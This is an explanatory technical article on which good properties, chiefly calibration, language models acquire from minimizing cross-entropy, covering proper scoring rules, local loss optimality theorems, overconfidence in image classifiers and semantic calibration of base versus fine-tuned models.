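# Which good properties of models come free with loss minimization

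## What it means for a property to come free with the loss

A language model is a program that takes the start of a document and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, developers adjust its parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, so that it predicts each next token in a huge body of text with as little error as possible. A formula called the loss measures that error.

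A free property is one that appears because it lowers the training loss, although nobody trained for it. The loss has no term for honesty, knowledge of the world or well-judged confidence, yet researchers have reported pretrained models whose probabilities match observed frequencies, and others whose internal activity separates true statements from false ones or tracks the situation a text describes. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses "for free" in much this sense, for a regularity that arises without any outside constraint imposing it. Free properties are useful to people who want honest and safe models because they need no human labels, but later training with a different loss may no longer favor them.

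### Next-token prediction and cross-entropy

Decades before today's language models, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of English texts to estimate how unpredictable written English is. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) observe in *Large language models and the entropy of English* that developers now train language models to get better at essentially the same game. Instead of guessing, the model spreads its probability over all possible tokens. Its loss on each token, called the cross-entropy loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats and is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for a probability of 1/2 and 4.6 for a probability of 1/100.

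Write p for the true probabilities of the next token in some context and q for the model's. The expected loss then splits in two:

−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of the data, H(p), which depends only on how unpredictable the text is. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q), which is never negative and equals zero only when q = p. So the loss is ideally minimized when the model matches the data distribution. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) attributes the entropy term, which would remain even for a perfect model, to information that matters for the text but is absent from the input, such as a writer's taste or an unstated requirement in a programming task.

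Real models fall well short of the ideal. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measured the loss of 77 public model checkpoints on recent web text. It fitted the loss as a floor of 0.317 nats per byte plus a reducible part that shrinks as a power of the number of parameters, with exponents between 0.19 and 0.31. With those exponents, halving the reducible part takes about 9 to 38 times as many parameters. The floor is a guess, with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334. A model's loss gives only an upper bound on the entropy of English, and Scheibner and colleagues found that the loss on web text was still falling at contexts of about 10,000 characters.

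Some of the gap may be impossible to close. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give the example of documents that begin "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". An author can easily produce such a document by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A model continuing the text from left to right has to factor the number, and it will fail once the number is large enough.

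### Proper losses and fine-tuning

Cross-entropy belongs to the family of proper losses, which grew out of the scoring of weather forecasts. A loss is proper if a forecaster who believes that an event has probability q minimizes the expected loss by stating q, and strictly proper if every other statement does worse. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits the first such rule to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misstating their beliefs. His squared loss is (v − y)², where v is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The expected value of every proper loss splits into an entropy and a divergence, as it does for cross-entropy. For squared loss, the entropy is q(1 − q) and the divergence is (v − q)². Many natural-looking losses are improper. For example, if an event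 happens 60% of the time, the expected absolute error |v − y| is lowest for a forecaster who states 100%.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Fine-tuning, or post-training, is any later training that turns a base model into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example answers with the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining. In preference training, they push the model toward answers that people prefer, or that a reward model trained on people's judgments scores highly. Two common methods are RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) and DPO (direct preference optimization). Reinforcement learning on checkable answers rewards the model when its final answer passes a program's check or matches an answer key.

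Maximizing a reward differs from minimizing a proper loss. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, point out that a model maximizes a simple reward by putting all its probability on the single best response, however uncertain the answer is, though in practice developers add a penalty for moving far from the pretrained distribution. Arguments about properties that come free with the loss therefore apply most directly to base models.

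### Four reasons a property might appear untrained

The simplest explanation for a good property of a base model is that the model which minimizes the loss perfectly would have it. For example, a model is calibrated if, among the cases it gives probability p, a fraction p turn out true. The true distribution is calibrated, so a model that matched it would be too. This argument is weak for real models because developers search restricted families of models. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) notes that such families are unlikely to contain the true distribution, and nothing guarantees that the best model in a restricted family has the good properties of a perfect model outside it.

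A better argument considers only small changes to the current model. If lacking a property means that an easy change would lower the loss, thorough training should already have made that change. A model can be far from the optimum even when no such change is available. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mention the extreme case of a model that ignores the context and always outputs the overall frequency of each token, which makes it perfectly calibrated but a very poor language model.

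Some properties appear because inferring a hidden variable helps to predict later text. In a corpus where half the documents use British spelling and half American, a model that never infers a document's dialect will give "colour" and "color" even odds every time, for a loss of 0.69 nats per choice. A model that infers the dialect from the first such word incurs that loss only once. The same logic could apply to a document's topic, its author's expertise or the position of pieces in a recorded chess game. Scheibner and colleagues describe the long decline of loss with context as the gradual identification of a variable shared by the whole text, though they give direct dependence between distant characters as another possible explanation.

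Theory only partly supports the hidden-variable argument. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) use an earlier model of text in which each document has a latent concept and the ideal predictor infers it from examples in the prompt. They proved that a predictor can have an arbitrarily small divergence from the ideal one and still fail to learn from the examples if the prompt is long enough. Such long prompts are so rare in the data that failing on them adds almost nothing to the divergence.

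Finally, the model may have copied the property from the data. If most people who write about the shape of the Earth say that it is round, a model that predicts their text well will mostly generate the same claim. A property copied this way may disappear if the model is trained on different text, whereas the pressure toward calibration is the same whatever the text contains.

### The test: could a simple change lower the loss?

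These explanations suggest testing any proposed free property by asking whether a model that lacks it could lower its loss with a simple change. If so, training pushes toward the property, and pushes harder the more the change would lower the loss and the more often the property would help.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 70% to each statement in a set, and 60% of the statements are true. The table shows the expected loss per statement for this forecast and three alternatives.

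| Forecast | Squared loss | Cross-entropy (nats) | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.240 | 0.673 | 0.48 |
| 70% | 0.250 | 0.696 | 0.46 |
| 100% | 0.400 | infinite | 0.40 |

Replacing 70% with 60% saves (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01 in squared loss. In cross-entropy it saves 0.6 log(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.3), or about 0.023 nats. Under either proper loss, the overconfident forecast does no better than a forecast of 50%. Under absolute error, the correction would increase the loss, so training on absolute error would push a model to become even more overconfident.

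The change is also simple, since it needs only a rule that turns 70% into 60% and no new knowledge of the world. Nakkiran and colleagues use the same numbers for a language model's answers and argue that pretraining should not miss such "easy wins". A model has local loss optimality if no simple adjustment of its outputs would lower the loss, and Błasiok and colleagues proved that a version of this condition is necessary and sufficient for approximate calibration. But to lower its confidence in an answer that can be worded in many ways, a language model needs some internal estimate of that confidence before it produces the first word.

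The corrected forecast is still poor because it does not help anyone tell true statements from false ones. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues split the reducible loss into a calibration error, which relabeling the forecasts can remove, and the information in the context that the model fails to use, which it can recover only by learning more. When they recalibrated 45 real models, loss on held-out text fell by less than 0.34%, compared with about 3% in the 70% example. At the level of single tokens, then, pretraining seems to remove nearly all of the calibration error.

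Cao and Vempala generalize the test considerably. Suppose a small program inspects k tokens of text at a time and flags those that break some rule, and it flags the model's continuations more often than real ones, by a margin α. One can then multiply the probability of every flagged continuation by e^(−α) and rescale the rest. They proved that doing this on suitably chosen blocks of text lowers the loss by at least α²/(4k) per token. For a margin of 10% and a window of ten tokens, the guaranteed gain is small, 0.00025 nats per token.

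Small programs of this kind will therefore find nothing wrong with a model that has the lowest loss in a suitable family, and nobody has to specify the rules in advance. The theorem covers recurrent neural networks, an older design than the transformers behind current language models. It also assumes that training finds the true minimum for a given network size, and its bound on running time grows faster than exponentially with the window. The theorem is therefore good evidence about which way minimizing loss pushes a model, but much weaker evidence about what any particular training run achieves.

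### What the test cannot reach

The loss is an average over the training text, so it places almost no constraint on inputs that the text never contains. Reizinger and colleagues showed this with a transformer trained on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. When they gave it prompts such as "abaa", which already break the ordering rule, the completed string still had equal numbers of each letter in 43.7% of cases. Two other models, trained with additional helpful or poisoned examples, reached the same minimal test loss but had very different success rates. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and its training method to settle on some solutions over others. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that a model can do well on its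 training loss and still act unsafely in a different setting.

A low loss also doesn't determine a model's internal representations. For a broad class that includes standard language models, two models with exactly the same output probabilities must, under a mild condition, have final internal representations that differ only by a linear transformation. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that this guarantee disappears when the probabilities are merely close. The paper constructs two models that assign nearly all their probability to the same answers but arrange the internal vectors for those answers differently. The arrangements stay different even as the divergence between the models shrinks toward zero. The paper also reports dissimilar representations in image classifiers that performed about equally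 well. In its synthetic experiments, wider networks had more similar representations, so scale may produce some of the similarity that the loss does not enforce. The loss favors a tidy internal representation of truth, for instance, only as far as the model's predictions depend on it.

The last gap is whatever the data gets wrong. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Such flaws in the data are also one source of hallucination, the fluent assertion of falsehoods. For example, Wagner and Abend use survey figures on American adults to sketch a distribution of answers about the shape of the Earth: 80% "round", 10% "flat" and 10% "not sure". A model that matched this distribution perfectly would say that the Earth is flat in about one answer in ten, possibly with complete confidence.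 Making it always answer "round" would raise its loss.

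## Why minimizing a proper loss tends to produce calibrated probabilities

Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, has an exact definition. Let f(x) be the probability that a predictor f gives to some event after seeing the information x, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The predictor is perfectly calibrated if, for every value v that it outputs,

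E[y | f(x) = v] = v.

A predictor is accurate if its outputs, compared case by case, are close to the true probabilities f*(x) = E[y | x]. Calibration instead compares each forecast with the average outcome over all the cases that share it, however different those cases are.

### A calibrated forecast can be useless

If it never rains in the dry half of the year and rains on 60% of days in the wet half, it rains on 30% of days overall.

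| Forecaster | Dry half | Wet half | Calibrated | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | yes | 0.210 |
| B | 10% | 80% | no | 0.145 |
| C | 0% | 60% | yes | 0.120 |

Forecaster A always states the base rate, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Forecaster B overstates the chance of rain in both seasons, but is far more useful and has a lower loss. A proper loss measures both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart, so a model can lower it by improving either one. For this reason, *Probability calibration*, in the user guide for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that a lower squared loss does not necessarily mean better calibration.

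Anyone who knows how often it rains after each of B's forecasts can turn B into C by replacing 10% with 0% and 80% with 60%, which lowers the squared loss by 0.025.

### Where the common argument fails

A perfect model would be calibrated, but a model trained on a proper loss may not be if it comes from a restricted family. Błasiok and colleagues give a simple example in which the best logistic regression is badly miscalibrated. People often assume that training on a proper loss always produces calibration. For example, an older edition of the scikit-learn guide stated that logistic regression "returns well calibrated predictions by default as it directly optimizes log-loss" (another name for cross-entropy).

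Logistic regression computes a score wx + b, called the logit, and converts it into the probability that y = 1 using the formula 1/(1 + e^(−(wx + b))). Training chooses the w and b that minimize cross-entropy. In the example, x is a single number. Half of the cases have y = 0, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half have y = 1, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. So y is always 0 when x is below −1 and always 1 when x is above 1. Half of all cases fall between −1 and 1, where the true probability that y = 1 is 1/2 at every x.

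By symmetry the best b is 0, and the expected loss is lowest when w is about 1.45.

| x | True probability | Best logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.05 |
| −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 |

When this model gives a probability of 79%, the event happens only half the time, and when it gives 95%, the event always happens. Its average forecast does equal the base rate of 50%. This property is weaker than calibration, and logistic regression guarantees it when developers add no penalty to the loss.

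The family also contains a perfectly calibrated model. Setting w to 0 gives a constant forecast of 0.5, with a loss of 0.693 nats. The best logistic regression has a loss of 0.424, so minimizing the loss moves the model away from calibration, because using x lowers the loss more than the miscalibration raises it. The true probabilities have a loss of 0.347. Relabeling the model's outputs is enough to reach them, with everything below 0.19 becoming 0, everything above 0.81 becoming 1, and the rest becoming 0.5. Logistic regression cannot make this change because its logit must be a straight line in x. The current scikit-learn guide makes a weaker claim than the old one, saying that logistic regression is "more likely" to be calibrated and that its demonstration uses data that fit the model's assumptions.

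### Calibration as local loss optimality

In the example, a simple relabeling of the forecasts would lower the loss, but the family does not allow it. Błasiok and colleagues show that minimizing a proper loss can fail to produce calibration only in this way. A post-processing function κ replaces each forecast v with a forecast κ(v). Their first result is that, for every strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no post-processing function lowers its expected loss.

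Suppose first that f is calibrated, so that the event happens in a fraction v of the cases in which f outputs v. Since the loss is proper, no other number has a lower expected loss on these cases, and replacing v with any other value κ(v) cannot help. Averaging over all values of v shows that the replacement cannot lower the overall expected loss. Now suppose that f is not calibrated, and let κ(v) be the true frequency of the event among the cases in which f outputs v. Because the loss is strictly proper, replacing v with κ(v) lowers the expected loss wherever the two differ. Such cases have positive probability because f is miscalibrated, so the overall expected loss falls.

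The proof doesn't require the loss to be near its minimum. Forecaster A in the rain example always gives the same forecast and has the highest loss of the three, but relabeling that forecast can't lower the loss. The result also explains why some older models, such as decision trees, should be calibrated on the data used to minimize their loss. A decision tree sorts cases into groups, called leaves, and outputs one number per leaf. Changing those numbers gives another decision tree, so a tree with the lowest loss already outputs the right frequency for every leaf.

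### The post-processing gap

Neural networks cannot represent every κ, since κ may jump sharply between nearby forecasts, and nobody expects the networks to be perfectly calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues therefore prove an approximate version in which κ(v) = v + η(v) and the correction η is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it differs between two forecasts by no more than the forecasts themselves differ. The post-processing gap of f, pGap(f), is the most that any such correction can reduce the expected squared loss.

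They also need a measure of calibration error that changes smoothly. The usual one, the expected calibration error or ECE, is the average distance between each forecast and the frequency that goes with it. Suppose that two cases are equally common, that the event never happens in one and always happens in the other, and that a predictor gives 0.5 to both. Its ECE is 0. If the forecasts move to 0.49 and 0.51, the ECE jumps to 0.49. The smooth calibration error avoids such jumps:

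smCE(f) = the maximum of E[(y − f(x)) η(f(x))] over all 1-Lipschitz functions η with values between −1 and 1.

Here η gives each forecast a weight that depends only on the forecast's value, positive where forecasts seem too low and negative where they seem too high. The smooth calibration error is large if these weights can correlate with the actual differences between outcomes and forecasts. Similar forecasts must get similar weights, so the forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51 have a smooth calibration error of only 0.0049. In general, the measure is linearly related to the distance between f and the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor.

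The main theorem ties the two quantities together for every predictor and every distribution of data:

smCE(f)² ≤ pGap(f) ≤ 2 smCE(f).

The left inequality shows that a predictor is nearly calibrated if no gentle correction can reduce its loss by much. For example, if no such correction reduces squared loss by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. The right inequality shows the converse, that no gentle correction can much reduce the loss of a nearly calibrated predictor. This form of local loss optimality is therefore both necessary and sufficient for approximate calibration.

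Both parts follow from expanding a square. After a correction η, the expected squared loss is

E[(y − f)²] − 2 E[(y − f) η(f)] + E[η(f)²].

The middle term can lower the loss by at most 2 smCE(f), and the last term can only raise it, which proves the upper bound. For the lower bound, take any η that the auditor might use and let β = E[(y − f) η(f)]. Applying the smaller correction βη changes the loss by −2β² + β² E[η(f)²], so the loss falls by at least β².

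Neither bound can be tightened. A constant forecast of 70% for an event that happens 60% of the time has a smooth calibration error of 0.1 and a gap of 0.01, which is the square of that error. The forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51 have a gap of 0.0097, almost twice their smooth calibration error.

Cross-entropy needs a different version because a small miscalibration can increase it without limit. If a predictor outputs nearly 0 and nearly 1 where the true probabilities are 10% and 90%, its smooth calibration error is only about 0.05, but its loss, and hence the possible reduction, grows toward infinity as the forecasts approach certainty. Błasiok and colleagues therefore correct the logit ln(v/(1 − v)) instead of the probability, by at most 4 in either direction. The gap for these corrections is at least 2 smCE(f)², so if none of them reduces the loss by more than 0.0002 nats, the smooth calibration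 error is again at most 0.01.

### Why training might close the gap

The theorem applies to any predictor, however it was produced, but it doesn't show whether training produces one with a small gap. Błasiok and colleagues say they have no complete proof of this for deep networks trained on natural data, partly because nobody has formally defined natural data or the architectures and training settings used in practice. They offer three partial explanations.

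The most informal argument is about the people who build networks. A gentle correction of the output is simple enough for a few extra layers to compute. If adding a layer and retraining would noticeably lower the test loss, the developers of a state-of-the-art network would probably have done it. This assumes that they care about the loss and that retraining would find the improvement.

A more formal explanation assumes an idealized training procedure that minimizes the squared loss plus a penalty λμ(f), where μ(f) measures the complexity of the model f, such as its number of layers. Suppose that correcting any model in the family gives another model in the family, and that the correction adds at most 1 to its complexity. Suppose also that f minimizes the total. Any corrected version of f has a total at least as high, but its penalty is at most λ higher, so its loss can be at most λ lower.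 The post-processing gap is therefore at most λ, and the smooth calibration error is at most √λ. Many theorists suspect that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, implicitly favors simple networks in a similar way. If this preference acts like the penalty described here, the result would apply to real networks.

This proof assumes access to the whole data distribution and leaves the penalty abstract. *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (Fujisawa and Futami, 2025) instead analyzes a finite training set and a penalty on the squared size of the model, which are what developers use in practice. It bounds the smooth calibration error on the training set by √(λ + ε), where ε is how far from the minimum training stopped. The bound for new data has extra terms, which shrink as the training set grows relative to the richness of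 the model family.

Fujisawa and Futami also examine the assumption that the family contains its own corrections, using kernel models, which predict from an input's similarity to the training examples. The assumption holds for the common Laplace kernel when the input is a single number. It fails for the Laplace kernel when the input has more than one number, and for the popular Gaussian kernel even when it has only one, so some very flexible models don't satisfy it. They still prove a guarantee for these cases, but it improves more slowly with more data.

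The remaining explanation is a conjecture about gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps that lower the loss. In a deep network, changing the function from f to a corrected f may take only a simple update. If so, gradient descent should have made the correction by the end of training whenever it would have lowered the loss. Błasiok and colleagues call this speculative. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (Futami and Nitanda, 2025) supports it for simpler models. To lower the squared loss, a forecast should move in the direction y − f(x), which also appears in the definition of smooth calibration error. An algorithm that makes the gradient with respect to its forecasts small therefore also makes the calibration error on its training data small. The paper uses this to derive guarantees for boosted decision trees, kernel boosting and two-layer networks,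 under conditions on each.

For language models, Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the equivalence extends from yes-or-no events to whole answers. They informally assume the other step, that pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused.

### Why image classifiers became overconfident

Small neural networks in 2005 were usually well calibrated. By 2017 the standard image classifiers were not, although they also minimized cross-entropy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a small network with a 1998 design to a modern 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures of 100 kinds of objects. The modern network misclassified fewer test images (27.8% versus 44.9%) but had a higher ECE (16.5% versus 4.9%), mostly because it was overconfident.

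Temperature scaling corrected most of this miscalibration. It divides all of a network's logits by one constant, chosen to minimize the loss on images held out from training. For the modern network, it cut the ECE to 1.3% and the test loss by 30%, from 1.50 to 1.04 nats, without changing any of the top answers. In theory, a miscalibrated model should allow an easy correction like this that lowers its loss, so the question is why training had not already made it.

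Training minimizes the loss on the training images, but calibration on new images depends on the loss on those new images. Once the network classifies nearly all the training images correctly, training can lower the loss further only by raising the network's confidence. Guo and colleagues saw the test loss rise late in training while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. Developers who judged their networks by the error rate therefore had a reason to keep training.

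Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, tested this explanation by measuring calibration on the training and test images separately. They trained networks to tell cars from trucks in synthetic pictures. One network trained on the same 10,000 images 100 times, and the other trained on a million different images once. Early in training, the network with repeated images had an ECE below 0.05 on both sets, even though it still misclassified more than 20% of the test images. Later its ECE on the training images approached zero, while its ECE on the test images rose almost to its test error rate, which is the ECE of a network that assigns 100% confidence to every prediction. The network trained only on new images stayed well calibrated on both sets.

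Across several architectures, the difference in ECE between training and test images was never larger than the difference in error rate. Carrell and colleagues describe this as a regularity with exceptions. Futami and Nitanda prove a related result: the smooth calibration error on new data is at most its value on the training data plus a term that shrinks with more data and grows with the richness of the model family.

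Recent work has found the same split in other systems. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang et al., 2026) reports that in models for image classification and multiple-choice questions, later training adds little accuracy but much calibration error. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (Deng, Cheng et al., 2026) studies models that build three-dimensional scenes from photographs and output a confidence C for every pixel. Their training loss for a pixel with error e is Ce − α log C, which is lowest on average when α/C equals the expected error. On new data, the errors were typically 2.4 times as large as the confidence implied. To rule out incomplete training, Deng and colleagues trained the part of a model that outputs confidence until it reached the optimum on its training scenes, but it was still overconfident on new scenes.

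### Newer classifiers and language models

The evidence from image models is mixed on whether small datasets caused the overconfidence of 2017 and larger ones would cure it. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga et al., 2021) compared 180 image models and found that several recent families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. But increasing one family's pretraining data from 1.3 million to 300 million images improved accuracy and had no consistent effect on calibration. Differences between architectures mattered more. Dataset size may still have played a part, because developers fine-tuned all these models on the same 1.3 million images afterwards, so the last stage of training still repeated a limited dataset. Even so, the amount of data cannot be the whole explanation for the overconfidence.

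Some still newer classifiers are underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found this in three recent architectures on ordinary test images. One of them, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of the images correctly with an ECE of 9.4%, which temperature scaling cut to 1.6%. Overfitting cannot explain underconfidence. A likelier cause is that developers now train classifiers with methods that alter the loss or the labels. Label smoothing, for example, trains a network toward a probability somewhat below 1 for the correct answer, so the true probabilities no longer minimize the loss. ConvNeXt is also evidence that builders of state-of-the-art networks sometimes leave easy improvements unused, at least when they compete on accuracy.

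Language model pretraining comes closer to what the theory assumes. The loss is plain cross-entropy, and developers judge the model by that loss. When a model trains on most of its data only once, most batches are new to it, so the loss on a batch before the update also estimates the loss on new text. A correction to the model's probabilities that would lower the loss on new text would then usually lower the training loss too.

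This may change as developers run short of new text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a shift toward many passes over a fixed corpus. In its experiments, a standard model's loss on held-out text was lowest after about 16 passes and then rose steadily. Developers who stop at the lowest point should avoid the worst of the overconfidence found in image classifiers in 2017, but those who continue because some other score is still improving would recreate the conditions that produced it.

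A language model can be poorly calibrated even if recalibrating it barely lowers its loss on held-out text. As Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out, that reduction is only a lower bound on the calibration error, because the theorem concerns the best possible correction and an experiment can try only a few. With tens of thousands of possible tokens, an untried correction might lower the loss more.

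## Calibration about the meaning of answers in language models

A language model outputs probabilities for tokens, but someone who asks it a question wants to know how likely the answer is to be right. When the whole answer is one token, as on a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" is the model's confidence in answer B. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that pretrained models' calibration on such questions improved with size. The paper also measured a model's confidence in a written answer by asking the model whether the answer was true or false and taking the probability of "true".

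Open-ended questions are harder because many strings can express the same answer. Asked for the capital of France, a model might assign 35% probability to "Paris", 25% to "It's Paris", 10% to "The capital of France is Paris" and 30% to answers that name Rome or Berlin. Its confidence in Paris is then 70%, although no single string has a probability above 35%.

Calibrated token probabilities don't guarantee that a model's 70% confidence in an answer is accurate. Token calibration is an average over all the tokens to which the model gave a particular probability, and most of them have more to do with grammar and style than with facts. If the model were right about only 60% of the capitals it named with 70% confidence, slight underconfidence about commas could offset that error in the average.

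### Measuring confidence by sampling

Nakkiran and colleagues measure a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times. They show it five example questions with answers, then the new question, and draw 50 answers at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A program or another language model shortens each answer to its core, such as "Paris", and groups the answers that mean the same thing. The share of answers in the largest group is the model's semantic confidence. The model is semantically calibrated if the largest group is correct for a fraction v of the questions with confidence v.

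Let B be the rule that sorts answers into groups, and let p(z | x) be the probability of the string z as an answer to the question x. The probability of group k is

π(k) = the sum of p(z | x) over all strings z that B places in group k.

If k* is the group with the highest probability and y is the correct answer, semantic calibration requires that, for every value v,

Pr[B places y in k* | π(k*) = v] = v.

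The definition covers only the model's top answer. A model that gives 70% to Paris could divide the other 30% badly between Rome and Berlin and still satisfy the definition. Nakkiran and colleagues also define a stronger version that covers the whole distribution over groups, but they don't expect it to appear in general, because it involves too many corrections to learn. The measurement is also approximate, since with 50 samples the standard error when estimating a true share of 70% is about 6.5 percentage points.

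### Semantic calibration as local loss optimality

The cross-entropy loss on a whole answer is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so training a model to predict the next token also trains it on whole answers. This lets Nakkiran and colleagues extend the link between calibration and local loss optimality from yes-or-no forecasts to text.

They consider corrections that depend only on the model's semantic confidence v. A function τ assigns each confidence level a number between −1 and 1. The correction multiplies the probability of every string in the largest group by e^τ(v), then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. This changes the model's confidence in Paris without changing how it divides that confidence between "Paris" and "It's Paris". They prove in Theorem 7 that, for any model, grouping rule and distribution of questions, the model is perfectly semantically calibrated if and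 only if no such correction lowers its expected loss.

Suppose the model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. Setting τ to −0.442 at that confidence level multiplies the probability of each string in the largest group by 0.643. Their total probability falls from 0.70 to 0.45, and rescaling brings it to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30) = 0.60. The correction reduces the loss by 0.023 nats per answer, the same as for a yes-or-no forecast.

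The idea of the proof is the same as for yes-or-no forecasts. If one applies a small fraction ε of a correction, the loss at first changes at the rate

E[τ(v)(v − c)],

where c is 1 if the largest group is correct and 0 if it is not. This rate is zero for every τ exactly when the model is calibrated, and because the loss is convex in ε, larger corrections cannot lower it then either. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove an approximate version.

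### Making the correction one token at a time

A language model cannot reweight whole answers directly. It has to choose its first token before the rest of the answer exists. Theorem 10 gives the change to each token's probability that has the same effect:

new probability ∝ old probability × [1 + (e^τ(v) − 1) g].

Here g is the probability that an answer that starts with the text so far plus this token falls in the largest group. The table continues the example, assuming that 70% of answers that start with "It's" go on to name Paris.

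| First token | g | Factor | Factor after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 1 | 0.643 | 0.86 |
| "It's" | 0.7 | 0.750 | 1.00 |
| "Rome" | 0 | 1 | 1.33 |

The correction doesn't change the probability of "It's" because that token gives no information about which city will follow. To make the correction, the model needs an estimate of v before it starts and an estimate of g at each step. It must be able to predict which answer it is likely to give, but not which answer is right. Theorem 10 shows that, given these estimates, a small circuit of fixed depth can compute the corrected probabilities.

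This completes the argument for semantic calibration, but only one of its three steps has a full proof.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| If a model can predict its own distribution of answers, the corrections are easy for it to learn. | Partly supported. Theorem 10 shows that a small circuit can represent them, not that training will find the circuit. |
| Pretraining leaves no easily learned correction unused. | Assumed. An earlier theorem supports a similar claim about minimizing the loss over slightly larger networks. |
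| If no correction lowers the loss, the model is semantically calibrated. | Proved, as is the converse (Theorem 7). |

The argument also assumes that the model's loss is locally optimal on the test questions, not just on its training text as a whole. Nakkiran and colleagues think this is plausible for familiar kinds of questions because pretraining text is so large and varied. They would expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because what people usually write about those topics is a poor guide to the correct answer.

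A base model should therefore be semantically calibrated when it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed. Researchers can check this condition without knowing any correct answers.

### Base models are calibrated at every size

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used up to 10,000 questions from each of four datasets: grade-school math problems (GSM8K), math problems mostly at competition level (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia questions (TriviaQA) and factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier models (SimpleQA). The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for the math problems only, after writing out their reasoning (chain-of-thought).

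Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without chain-of-thought. Answering in full sentences made little difference, even though the example answers in the prompt were deliberately worded in different ways. The theory predicts this if calibration depends on the meaning of an answer and not on its phrasing.

Size made little difference either. Even models with less than a billion parameters were well calibrated, and calibration error had no visible relationship with accuracy. A weak model gets many questions wrong, but its 50 answers also differ more from one another. The theory requires only that a model can predict its own answers, not that it is capable. Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, saw calibration improve with size on multiple-choice questions.

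### Fine-tuned models are mostly overconfident

The theory makes no prediction about models trained with an improper loss. Many of the fine-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence, as one would expect from training that rewards the single best answer.

To separate the effects of different training methods, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training with DPO. The DPO version was much worse calibrated than the other two. This fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning uses cross-entropy, but the result comes from a single family of models. In the abstract of their November 2025 preprint, they blamed "RL instruction-tuning" for the loss of calibration. The abstract of the version published at ICLR 2026 refers more broadly to "instruction-tuning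 procedures".

Later work mostly agrees that fine-tuning harms calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tested the effect of the training separately from that of the chat format that usually comes with it, and traced the problem to the training. But *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), which tested models on sorting users' requests by purpose, found that the fine-tuned model was better calibrated than its base model in three of eight pairs. In one pair, the expected calibration error was 0.173 for the base model and 0.066 for the fine-tuned one. The study used an approximate measure of confidence in a model's text rather than the share of sampled answers with the same meaning.

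### Why chain-of-thought makes base models underconfident

Chain-of-thought helps with hard problems because it lets the model reach answers it could not have produced immediately. For the same reason, the model usually can't predict its final answer from the question alone, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration. On both math datasets, base models that were calibrated when they answered immediately became miscalibrated when they reasoned first.

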